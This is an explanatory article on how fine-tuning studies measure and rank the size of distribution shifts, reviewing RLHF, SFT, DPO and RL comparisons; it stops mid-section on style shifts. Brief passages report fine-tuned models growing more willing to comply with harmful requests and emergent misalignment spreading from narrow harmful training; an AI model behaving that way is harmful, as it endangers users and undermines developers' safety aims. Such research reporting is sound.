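# How fine-tuning studies define and measure the size of a distribution shift

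## What it means to say that one shift is larger than another

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data on which people later test or use it. Such shifts affect practically every deployed language model, because users make requests unlike any in the training data. Researchers therefore test models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and some claim that a result holds, or that one training method gains an advantage over another, as the test data move *further* from the training data.

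Saying that one shift is larger than another requires a measure, and the field has no standard one. Studies have ordered test sets by subject matter, by length, by distances between numerical encodings of the text, by changes in a model's internal states, and by how well training carries over. These measures may not put the same test sets in the same order.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but often fails to follow instructions. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to a particular use by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

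The two kinds of fine-tuning that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to example prompts. In RLHF, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) studies a pipeline in which RLHF starts from the SFT model and includes a penalty for moving too far from it. An "SFT versus RLHF" comparison of this sort therefore compares one model before and after an extra stage of training.

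### Four choices behind every comparison

For decades the usual test of a language system was to split one body of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Test data of this kind are in-distribution (ID): new examples, but from the same source and in the same mixture as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different distribution. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on more Reddit posts (ID) and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (OOD). The drop from one score to the other is the generalisation gap:

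generalisation gap = ID score − OOD score

A small gap means that a model's performance drops little when the data change. A model with a small gap can still perform poorly, since one that scores 30 on every test set has a gap of zero. In the Reddit experiment, RLHF beat SFT on both test sets, but the two methods had similar gaps.

To measure one gap, a study has to choose a training set, a test set and a score. To show how the gap changes as the shift grows, it also needs more than one OOD test set and a rule that orders them from near to far.

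Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, specify their training data, their test data, how they rank shifts by size and how they score performance. They train on real prompts and answers from WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI's models, which they sorted by month, type of user and location. They test on prompts from a different month, user group or place, which gives 192 pairings of training and test sets. They rank the pairings by statistical measures of how far the two sets of text diverge. To score performance, a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a rival whose training data included the test prompts' month, user group or place. On prompts from month 7, one model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons with a rival trained on months 0 to 7.

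The choice of score is easy to overlook, but it can change the result. Kirk and colleagues computed the generalisation gap from each model's win rate against reference answers, and on one of their OOD sets they found no difference between SFT and RLHF. When they compared the two models directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on that OOD set than on the ID set.

Authors omit the ordering rule more often than any of the others, and many never check that there is a shift at all. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing. They created a category called "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without examining how the test data relate to the training data, and found that the share of such studies had been rising. Seegmiller and Preum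 criticise more recent work on the robustness of large language models for the same reason.

### New inputs and new answers

Two test sets can also differ from the training data in different ways, and then it is not obvious that one scale fits both. The standard split starts from the fact that a dataset has inputs x and right answers y, and that their joint distribution factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

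A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not which answer is right for a given input. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained to summarise news articles receives a cooking recipe. The text is unfamiliar, but what makes a summary good has not changed.

A concept shift changes which label is correct for a given input. Hupkes and colleagues, who call it "label shift", give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A measure based only on the words would give a distance of zero between the two cases, although a model trained on software reviews would misclassify the phrase every time it appeared in a mascara review.

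With language models, changing the prompt can turn one kind of shift into the other. If the prompt also states that the product is mascara, the model receives a new input rather than a familiar one with a contradictory answer. This is partly why most of the experiments in the Hupkes review concern covariate shift, and Seegmiller and Preum also treat changes in user prompts as covariate shift.

Measuring covariate shift and concept shift separately and adding the results does not always work, because the usual measure of concept shift can be undefined. That measure is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over the inputs, where f_S(x) is the right answer to x in the training domain and f_T(x) is the right answer in the test domain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this average has no definite value when the test data include inputs of a kind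 that the training data lack. The training domain does not determine a right answer for those inputs, so f_S(x) can be anything, and so can the average. Test data that are far from a model's training data usually include such inputs.

Chen and Xia fix this by using optimal transport to match training inputs with test inputs so that the matched inputs are as close together as possible overall, with an added term that makes the matching unique. The size of the covariate shift is the overall distance between matched inputs, and the size of the concept shift is the average difference between their correct answers. Chen and Xia prove that error in the test domain can exceed error in the training domain by no more than a weighted sum of these two sizes.

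This bound is about as rigorous as measures of shift size get, but it has limitations. It is an upper bound, so a large shift allows a large drop in performance but doesn't guarantee one. The covariate part is weighted by how abruptly the model's output changes with its input, so the same distance can allow a larger drop for one model than for another. The bound also requires a distance between any two single inputs, which somebody has to choose when the inputs are English prompts.

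### Out of which distribution?

"Out of distribution" (OOD) has a clear meaning for a model trained on only one dataset, but a fine-tuned language model has at least two training distributions. If a model is fine-tuned on Reddit posts, news articles are OOD relative to its fine-tuning data, but the web text used to pretrain it almost certainly included many news articles. Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy distinguishes the shift between fine-tuning data and test data from the shift between pretraining data and test data.

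The second of these is hard to establish, because developers often do not disclose what went into pretraining. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one therefore often cannot tell whether a model succeeds on unfamiliar data because of fine-tuning or because it saw similar data in pretraining. Work on image models suggests that the distinction matters. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes reducing a web-scale image collection to natural photographs, so that drawings and other renditions were new to a model trained on it. The difficulties that earlier models had with unfamiliar styles returned, and the paper concludes that web-scale training merely creates an "illusion" of OOD generalisation.

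In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) argue that when a hard new benchmark appears, developers gather or generate post-training data that resemble it, so the benchmark stops being OOD. To show how much post-training can do alone, they skipped pretraining and ran only SFT on large sets of worked solutions. A 14-billion-parameter model still reached 51% on a competitive programming benchmark. The makers of the training sets had filtered out close matches to the test problems, so the training data shared the general type of problem with the test, not the specific problems.

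One solution is to give up realism. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports training a small model from scratch on simple synthetic stories that should contain no typos, then adding typos to a chosen percentage of the words in the test stories. The reference point and the ordering are both unambiguous, since a test set with more misspelt words is further from the training data, but nobody can do this with a commercial model.

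Fine-tuning studies generally use the fine-tuning data as the reference point because researchers chose those data and can inspect them. This convention is sensible, but it leaves pretraining coverage as a possible confound. Much can also change without the text looking strange. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad pretraining makes more inputs familiar, while the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy can still differ in use.

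### The same scores in two orders

Suppose a study compares two fine-tuning methods, A and B, on one ID test set and two OOD sets, X and Y. The numbers are invented.

| Method | ID score | Score on X | Score on Y | Gap on X | Gap on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 72 | 61 | 58 | 11 | 14 |

B's advantage here means A's gap minus B's gap. It is 10 − 11 = −1 on X, where B does very slightly worse, and 30 − 14 = 16 on Y. If Y is the further set, B's advantage grows with the shift. If X is the further set, the advantage shrinks with the shift and disappears where it would be most useful. The scores fit both readings because the table doesn't give the order of X and Y.

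Both methods may do worse on Y because its questions are harder, not because Y is further from the training data. Method A might have struggled on Y even if its training data had matched. If "further" just means "where scores drop more", then the statement that scores drop as the shift grows is true by definition, so it is not a finding.

Two OOD test sets allow only one comparison between a smaller shift and a larger one. Kirk and colleagues rely on such a comparison when they suggest that RLHF's advantage over SFT grows with the shift. To support this, they need both the scores and an argument that one test set is further from the training distribution than the other.

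In published results, which of two shifts looks larger can depend on the model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge the logical relation between two sentences. In one experiment, they trained the models on SNLI, a dataset built on photo captions. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% in-distribution and the largest OLMo2 model 98.0%. On SciTail, which is built from science questions, they scored 76.8% and 60.7%. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat superficial shortcuts, they scored 49.7% (no better than chance) and 69.6%. The drop from the in-distribution score was therefore larger on PAWS for the OPT model, but larger on SciTail for the OLMo2 model.

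Subtracting gives OLMo2 a gap 18 points wider than OPT's on SciTail and 18 points narrower on PAWS. Whether OLMo2's advantage grows or collapses as the shift gets larger depends on whether the trick sentences in PAWS are further from photo captions than the science questions in SciTail are, and one could argue either way. This example compares pretrained models rather than fine-tuning methods, and each model had only 128 training examples, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

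Boglioni and colleagues also tracked scores on seven OOD sets during fine-tuning, removed the part that the ID score predicted, and checked whether the remainders moved together. For some pairs of test sets, the remainders moved together in one model and in opposite directions in another. If test sets could be ranked by a single distance that mattered in the same way to every model, we would expect these relationships to be more consistent across models.

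Researchers who want to put X and Y in order have five ways of doing it:

- Judgement. Someone who knows the data looks at both sets and decides that Y is less like the training data.
- A held-out attribute. The researcher picks one property, such as topic or length, and restricts the training data along it. If the training texts are short, X has medium ones and Y has long ones, Y is further.
- Text distance. A separate program turns every text into a list of numbers, and the numbers for Y lie further from those for the training set.
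- Distance inside the model. Prompts from Y produce internal states, in the very model under study, that are less like the states that training prompts produce.
- Observed transfer. The researcher trains on the original data, sees how much of the effect shows up on each set, and counts Y as further if less of it does.

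## Ranking test sets by judgement

Researchers often order their test sets by inspecting them and judging how far each is from the training data. For a model trained to summarise Reddit posts, for example, it is clear without a formula that news articles are further away than other Reddit posts.

There is a good case for ranking test sets by judgement, because realistic test sets differ from the training data in several respects at once. News articles cover different topics from Reddit posts, in a different tone, and readers want different things from a summary of them. A measure of length or vocabulary captures only part of this. A person who knows the data can weigh all of it, including changes in what counts as a good answer. Judgement also lets researchers test on data that people care about, instead of data built to vary in one respect. OpenAI also relied on judgement to order its series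 of tests, which runs from questions through chat to agentic work.

Judgement can rank test sets by how far they are from the training data, but it doesn't measure the distances, and other people can check the ranking only by making their own. People can also easily confuse "further from the training data" with "harder", since they would expect a lower score in both cases.

### Where the widening claim comes from

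Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger".

Their main experiments use LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. For the move from Reddit posts to news articles, they ran SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries and trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. For instruction following, they used models that the makers of AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from human feedback, had already trained and released. They tested these models on three sets of instructions:

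- Self-Instruct (ID): new instructions that a language model wrote by the same procedure as the training instructions.
- AlpacaEval (OOD): instructions from a variety of open-source instruction and dialogue datasets.
- Sequential Instructions (OOD): requests with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there.

GPT-4 judged the answers. RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but its generalisation gap was much smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. The two methods had similar gaps on AlpacaEval and news articles.

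AlpacaEval is also the OOD set on which RLHF gained about 3.5 points when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly. Best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, gained about as much.

Kirk and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They call the results "mixed" after controlling for in-distribution performance. RLHF generalised better than SFT on the most difficult instruction-following shift, but "similarly or slightly worse than SFT" on less difficult ones. When generalisation is measured by the generalisation gap, the only evidence that RLHF's advantage grows with the shift is therefore the step from AlpacaEval to Sequential Instructions.

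### Is Sequential Instructions further away?

Kirk and colleagues call AlpacaEval the easier OOD task and Sequential Instructions the harder one, and in one chart they place the three test sets along an arrow marked "More OOD". They order the tests this way because a model has to complete every step of a sequential request to produce a good answer. This is a reason to expect the test to be hard, but it does not show that the test is far from the training data.

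The origin of the test sets suggests the opposite order. The researchers made Sequential Instructions by adapting the procedure that produced the training instructions, changing its example instructions and its prompt to ask for linked steps. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the new instructions, and it had also written the answers on which the SFT model trained. AlpacaEval comes from several outside datasets. Sequential Instructions is arguably further from the training data in structure, and AlpacaEval in source and style.

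If AlpacaEval is the test set further from the training data, the same scores show that RLHF has an advantage on the smaller shift but not on the larger one. I don't think the evidence settles which order is right. A ranking by people who had not seen the scores would have helped.

The summarisation result also fits the claim poorly. Kirk and colleagues describe news articles as a very different domain from Reddit posts and attribute the drop in scores to the difficulty of the shift. If RLHF's advantage generally grew with shift size, one would expect it to grow here, but the gaps were similar. The claim could still hold if shifts are comparable only within a task, but that would leave only two OOD sets.

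To check GPT-4 as a judge, human labellers and GPT-4 both compared model summaries with reference summaries for 25 inputs from each summarisation test set.

| Judge | Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Humans | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Humans | RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 |

RLHF has the smaller gap when GPT-4 is the judge, and SFT does when humans are. With 25 inputs per test set, this difference could easily be chance, and on the full test sets GPT-4 found similar gaps. On individual items, GPT-4 and the humans agreed about as often on news as on Reddit posts. But if a judge becomes slightly harsher on one method's style when the domain changes, that alone could widen the measured gap.

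### Splitting Reddit three ways

In Appendix J of their paper, Kirk and colleagues describe a second set of summarisation experiments, which used OPT, an older family of models from Meta, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Instead of moving to news articles, they divided the Reddit data into a training part and an OOD part in three ways:

- By length. They trained on posts shorter than 245 words (the median) and tested on longer ones.
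- By sentiment. An off-the-shelf classifier rated how positive each post was. They trained on the less positive half and tested on the more positive half.
- By forum. They trained on r/relationships, which supplies about 60% of the posts, and tested on posts from all other forums.

A separate reward model scored the summaries. It was trained on the full set of human preferences so that its training data included both sides of each split.

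Averaged over Kirk and colleagues' three splits, RLHF generalised better than SFT. The RLHF gap also shrank more clearly than the SFT gap as the models got larger. These results don't show that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift, because Kirk and colleagues never say which split has the largest shift. Each split has one ID set and one OOD set, and the headline comparison pools all three splits.

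For SFT, only the length split produced a marked gap, while the forum and sentiment splits produced negligible ones. If asked to rank the splits afterwards, many people would probably guess that the forum split, which goes from relationship advice to posts about dogs, running and personal finance, is a bigger change than the length split, which goes from short posts to long ones. Either that guess is wrong or the larger shift produced the smaller gap.

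Ranking the splits by how much SFT suffers would be circular, since almost any other method looks better where SFT does unusually badly.

If anything, the appendix weakens the claim that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift. Judged by eye, each of the three Reddit splits is a smaller shift than the move from Reddit to news. RLHF had the smaller average gap on the Reddit splits but no clear advantage on news, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and scores.

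### The same shift with more methods

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with newer models and more training methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with SFT and five preference-learning methods, three of which matter most here. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model using pairs of answers that people have already compared, without a separate reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt.

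These are the win rates against reference summaries, with GPT-5-nano as judge. Every model except the base models had trained only on Reddit data.

| Training | Llama on Reddit | Llama on news | Llama gap | OLMo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 2.64 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 4.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | −0.96 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 6.51 |
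| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 8.30 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of preferences, specialise too much in the source domain, and that GRPO avoids this. DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's, which supports their conclusion. But DPO, PPO and GRPO score within two points of each other on news, so almost all of the difference between their gaps comes from the Reddit scores. DPO improved greatly on Reddit posts, while PPO has a negative gap largely because it scored 15 points lower on them than the SFT model it started from. Someone who needs a news summariser would have little reason to prefer the method with the smallest gap.

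The OLMo results reverse the order, with GRPO having the largest gap in the table and DPO almost none. The training data, test data and judge are the same, so any ranking of shifts by eye would give the two models the same shift. The claim that "reinforcement learning is more robust to large shifts" would be true for only one of the two models.

Llama already had a 29-point gap before any fine-tuning, so part of the later gaps must come from something other than distance from the fine-tuning data, such as the difficulty of the news test.

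But distance also seems to matter. When Karouzos and colleagues added news summaries to Llama's SFT data, the gap fell from 23.50 to 4.25. In another experiment, they had a larger model write the training answers. The SFT gap was 28.26 when the prompts came from Reddit and 12.33 when they came from news. The same model wrote both sets of answers, so the improvement came mostly from the domain of the training data. These results support the everyday judgement that news is far from Reddit, but they don't measure how far.

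### A near shift, and a judge that may miss it

Karouzos and colleagues also tested a shift they call "near". They trained models on answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and tested them on questions from AskCulinary, a forum about cooking. The format stays the same and the subject changes. Llama's gaps on this task were close to zero. Llama trained with DPO, for example, scored 60.73 on engineering questions and 61.45 on cooking questions.

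On Llama, at least, the gaps were small for the shift that looks small and large for the one that looks large, as ranking by judgement would predict. But the two tasks differ in more than distance, and the researchers found that the judge partly explained the result. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model wrote about soaking up fat, preventing smoke and avoiding oven fires. It had learned how to answer only from the engineering forum, and the judge counted such answers as helpful.

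When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, the DPO model's score on cooking questions fell from 61.45 to 57.62, and the SFT model's fell from 60.08 to 57.06. The score of a model trained on cooking answers from the larger model rose from 75.52 to 79.00. The shift had changed what a good answer looks like, but the original judge's scores did not reflect this. A small gap in scores can therefore mean either that the shift is small or that the score does not measure what changed.

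In their safety test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on examples about cybercrime and tested them on examples about violence and physical harm. Before any training, Llama's safety score (the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag) was 5.5 points lower on violence than on cybercrime, while OLMo's was 12.3 points higher. The wording of the two categories would not have led a reader to expect opposite results.

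### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

A parallel dispute concerns SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, such as puzzles and mathematics. The reward there usually comes from a program that checks the answer, rather than from a model of human preferences. Both sides have tested "out of distribution", but they have used the term to mean very different things.

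Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave the dispute its slogan. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows directions through city streets. Their OOD tests change one thing at a time:

- The value of face cards. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13.
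- The names of directions. The model trains with "north" and "east" and has to answer with "left" and "right".
- The colour of the cards. The model trains on black suits and meets red ones in the test.
- The city. The model trains on routes in New York and navigates in other cities around the world.

RL improved OOD performance in every case and SFT made it worse. On the text version of the navigation task, both methods started from a model that chose the right step 80.8% of the time with the new direction names. RL raised this to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%.

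Chu and colleagues don't rank these changes, and it would be hard to do so by eye. On the version of the task with images, SFT wiped out nearly all of the starting score when the names of the directions changed (from 35.7% to 2.5%) and about a third of it when the cities changed (from 16.7% to 11.1%). Yet a foreign city looks like a bigger change than a few different words in the prompt. The starting scores differ, so the comparison is rough.

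#### What the model was failing to do

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) explained why those few words mattered so much, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on small Sokoban puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then varied either the command names or the puzzle's difficulty.

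When the researchers renamed the Sokoban commands, the success rate of a Qwen model trained only on answers fell from 98% to zero. They then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt specifies the new commands but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play the game, but it ignored the new instructions because they had never varied during training.

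The remedy was to give the commands random names in each training example. Lin and colleagues also tried training on worked reasoning in addition to answers. These are the success rates for the Qwen model:

| Training | Original test | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
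| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Whether RL or plain SFT does better "out of distribution" depends on what the term means, even for the same training runs. RL beats plain SFT by a wide margin when the commands are renamed. When the puzzles are bigger, plain SFT does better than RL on the larger grids and about equally well with two boxes.

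Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise as well as RL when it has suitable data, but there are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, varied training names change the shift itself. A model trained on thousands of random command names has in effect been trained on the rule that commands can be called anything, so another new name is hardly OOD for it. The researchers may have made the shift smaller rather than made SFT better at crossing a large one. Second, the worked reasoning came from a model that had already gone through RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT results depend on RL having worked first.

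#### From renamed commands to other subjects

More recent studies count whole subjects as OOD. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on programming, science and general knowledge. They used only SFT, to see whether earlier researchers had stopped training too soon.

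In one supervised fine-tuning experiment, performance on subjects other than the one trained on first fell and then recovered as training continued. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B scored 92.9% on MATH500, a mathematics test, and 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A run with eight passes, larger batches and the same number of updates scored 95.1% and 63.3%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 46 percentage points to 32, although the test sets were the same. A researcher who compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning after one pass would therefore blame supervised fine-tuning for a gap that more passes reduce.

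Ren and colleagues found that their models became better at science and programming but more willing to comply with harmful requests, often after reasoning that a request was for educational purposes. Science questions and harmful requests are both outside a mathematics dataset. It is not obvious which are further outside, but whether SFT appears to generalise depends on which are used as the test set.

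Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT with RL, again after training on mathematics. Their OOD score is the average of twelve tests, which include medicine, planning, flight booking, physical common sense, and questions in Chinese and Indonesian. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.8 before training, 43.8 after RL, and 38.7 after SFT on one correct solution per problem, written by the RL-trained model.

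RL did better overall, but its lead was very uneven. It led by 26 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 18 on MMLU-Pro+, which builds on it. Those two tests account for nearly three quarters of the total difference. RL's average lead on the other ten was 1.6 points, and SFT was ahead by 8 on the planning test. Some scores also suggest a problem other than weak reasoning. After SFT on solutions from a different model, Qwen3-14B, the model got 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. The most likely explanation is that the model rarely gave its answer in a form that the scoring program accepted.

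RL had trained on eight attempts at each problem, including wrong ones, while SFT had trained on one, so Hou and colleagues then made the comparison fairer by giving SFT as many attempts as RL. SFT scored 43.7. When a tenth of those attempts came from Qwen3-14B, it scored 44.4, slightly ahead of RL. I would call this a tie, since the standard errors are about 0.4 and cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, which the researchers did not repeat. As in the Sokoban experiments, most of the SFT data came from a model that had been through RL, so the result is evidence about the training objective more than about whether RL is needed at all. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, also looks for an explanation in the data and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

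None of these studies of mathematics training orders its OOD tests from near to far, so none of them tests whether RL's advantage widens. Hou and colleagues do, however, prove a result about a very simple model in which it does. Suppose each question has K correct methods of solution, and p is the share of the SFT answers to that question that use a particular method. Each test prompt contains the clue for only one method. The theorem covers two cases:

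- If p ≥ 1/log K for every method that the test requires, SFT's error is at most of order 1/K³. RL's error has the same bound.
- If p ≤ 1/K for every method that the test requires, SFT is right at most half the time. RL's bound does not change.

In this model, a test set is further away when it requires methods that are rarer in the SFT data, and RL's advantage appears once they are rare enough. The model has a single attention layer and takes a single training step, so the theorem is at most a suggestion about real systems. A reader also cannot tell from a test set alone how rare its methods are in the SFT data. Hou and colleagues had another language model label the solutions in their training data by method, and it identified 138 methods.

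## Holding out one attribute: topic, style, length or difficulty

When a summariser trained on Reddit posts does worse on news articles, it is hard to tell which difference between the two kinds of text caused the drop. Splitting the data on one named property avoids this problem. With Kirk and colleagues' length split, for example, readers know what changed and can repeat the split without relying on anyone's judgement.

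Hupkes and colleagues write the general procedure as a formula. Researchers start from one pool of data, pick a property τ (such as length) and apply a rule f that selects examples by their value of τ:

p_train(x, y) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

p_test(x, y) = p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

In practice, this takes four steps:

1. Give every example a value of the property, such as a topic label or a word count.
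2. Decide which values the training data may include.
3. Set aside some examples with those values as the ID test set, and fine-tune on the rest.
4. Test the model on examples with the other values.

| Property | Training data | OOD test data | Possible grade | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | All topics but one | The missing topic | Share of topics held out | Vocabulary, style, difficulty |
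| Style or format | Requests in one form | Similar requests in another form | Share of the text that changes | Familiarity from pretraining, the expected form of the answer |
| Length | Texts up to a limit | Longer texts | Test length divided by longest training length | Number of steps, chances to make a mistake |
| Difficulty | Easy questions | Harder questions | Number of difficulty bands between them | Subject, length, room for improvement |

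Such a split specifies what shifted but not by how much, and total variation distance, a standard statistical measure, can't show how large the shift is. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of examples. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on test error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. If a model trains on strings of up to 40 symbols and is tested only on longer ones, the set of all strings of up to 40 symbols has probability 1 in training and 0 in testing. The distance is therefore 1, the maximum, whether the test strings have 41 symbols or 20,000. The same is true of any split that holds out an attribute completely, and at that distance the bound no longer rules out any test error.

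Studies therefore have to grade the shift by the property itself. Zhao and colleagues graded their tests by how many of the required operations were new to the model. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. The first, f1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and the second, f2, moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write out the steps and the answer.

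| Test | Entirely correct | Average edit distance from the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One known and one new operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0.30 |

The share of entirely correct answers falls only at the first step away from the training data, but performance measured by edit distance keeps getting worse at later steps. Harder test problems can't explain all of this further decline, because the second and fourth rows can use the same test problem (f2 applied twice) with different training data.

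Most of the field uses less clearly defined properties. In the papers that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed, which date from 2022 or earlier, more than 30% of the experiments tested generalisation across domains. Robustness to misleading patterns was the next most common, followed by new tasks and new combinations of known parts. But Hupkes and colleagues point out that "domain" has no precise definition and can refer to topic, style or both, so it is not really a single attribute. Nearly half of the experiments compared datasets that already differed, instead of splitting one dataset on a chosen property. Only 11% used fully generated data, which gives researchers the most control.

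Their taxonomy classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, the source of the data and the stage of training at which the shift occurs. It has no category for the size of the shift.

### Leaving out one topic

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small, older language model, to tell human writing from machine writing. Their main data came from MAGE, a benchmark with ten domains and text from 27 models. In each of ten rounds, they trained a detector on nine domains and tested it on the tenth. They measured how much machine-written text it caught with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

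A detector trained and tested on all ten domains caught 80%. On held-out domains, the average was 59%, ranging from 27% on a set of news articles to 87% on arguments from a Reddit debating forum. The results differed by 60 points even though every round held out the same share, one domain in ten. Some of this difference is probably noise, because each domain had only 500 human texts, so the threshold depended on about five of them. Some must also come from differences in difficulty, since the detector that hadn't been trained on the debating forum did better there than the detector trained on all ten domains did on familiar data.

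Counting the attributes that change doesn't reliably rank shifts either. Shen and colleagues also took a detector trained on MAGE and tested it on HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers. They describe this as a harder test because both the topics and the source of the machine text change. The detector caught 90% of the machine text, more than on MAGE. The most likely explanation is that early ChatGPT answers are easy to spot.

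Topics can also be related, which affects how much a model learns about one from another. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. Jo measured error with Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. When Jo split the questions at random, fine-tuning reduced the average error on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13.

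Jo then sorted a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics: COVID, the environment, technology, the culture surrounding technology, gender, politics, trust and religion. Jo fine-tuned on one topic at a time and tested on the others. With one exception, fine-tuning on any topic reduced the error on every other topic. The largest improvements were from COVID to trust, from politics to trust, and from technology to the culture surrounding it. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how correlated the topics are.

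This is plausible, but Jo didn't measure how closely the topics were related before looking at the results. Some of the transfer between topics may also come from the model learning that people disagree. In the experiment with the random split, Jo tried adjusting only the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. This reduced the error from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, without teaching the model anything about any topic. However, learning that people disagree wouldn't explain why some pairs of topics transfer better than others.

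Researchers also compare topics when they study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated domains. A model may learn some of these datasets more thoroughly than others, which complicates the comparison. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 learning schedules for one model and one fine-tuning domain, none of which gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If this holds across datasets, harm may appear to spread further from one topic than from another only because the model learned that topic better.

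### Changing style or format

Researchers build a style split by keeping the content of the requests and changing their form, for example by translating them or setting them in a story. They can instead rewrite the training data, such as by turning advice into code. A small change in form can have a very large effect, as the renamed Sokoban commands showed, so the share of the text that changes can be a poor measure of the shift's size.

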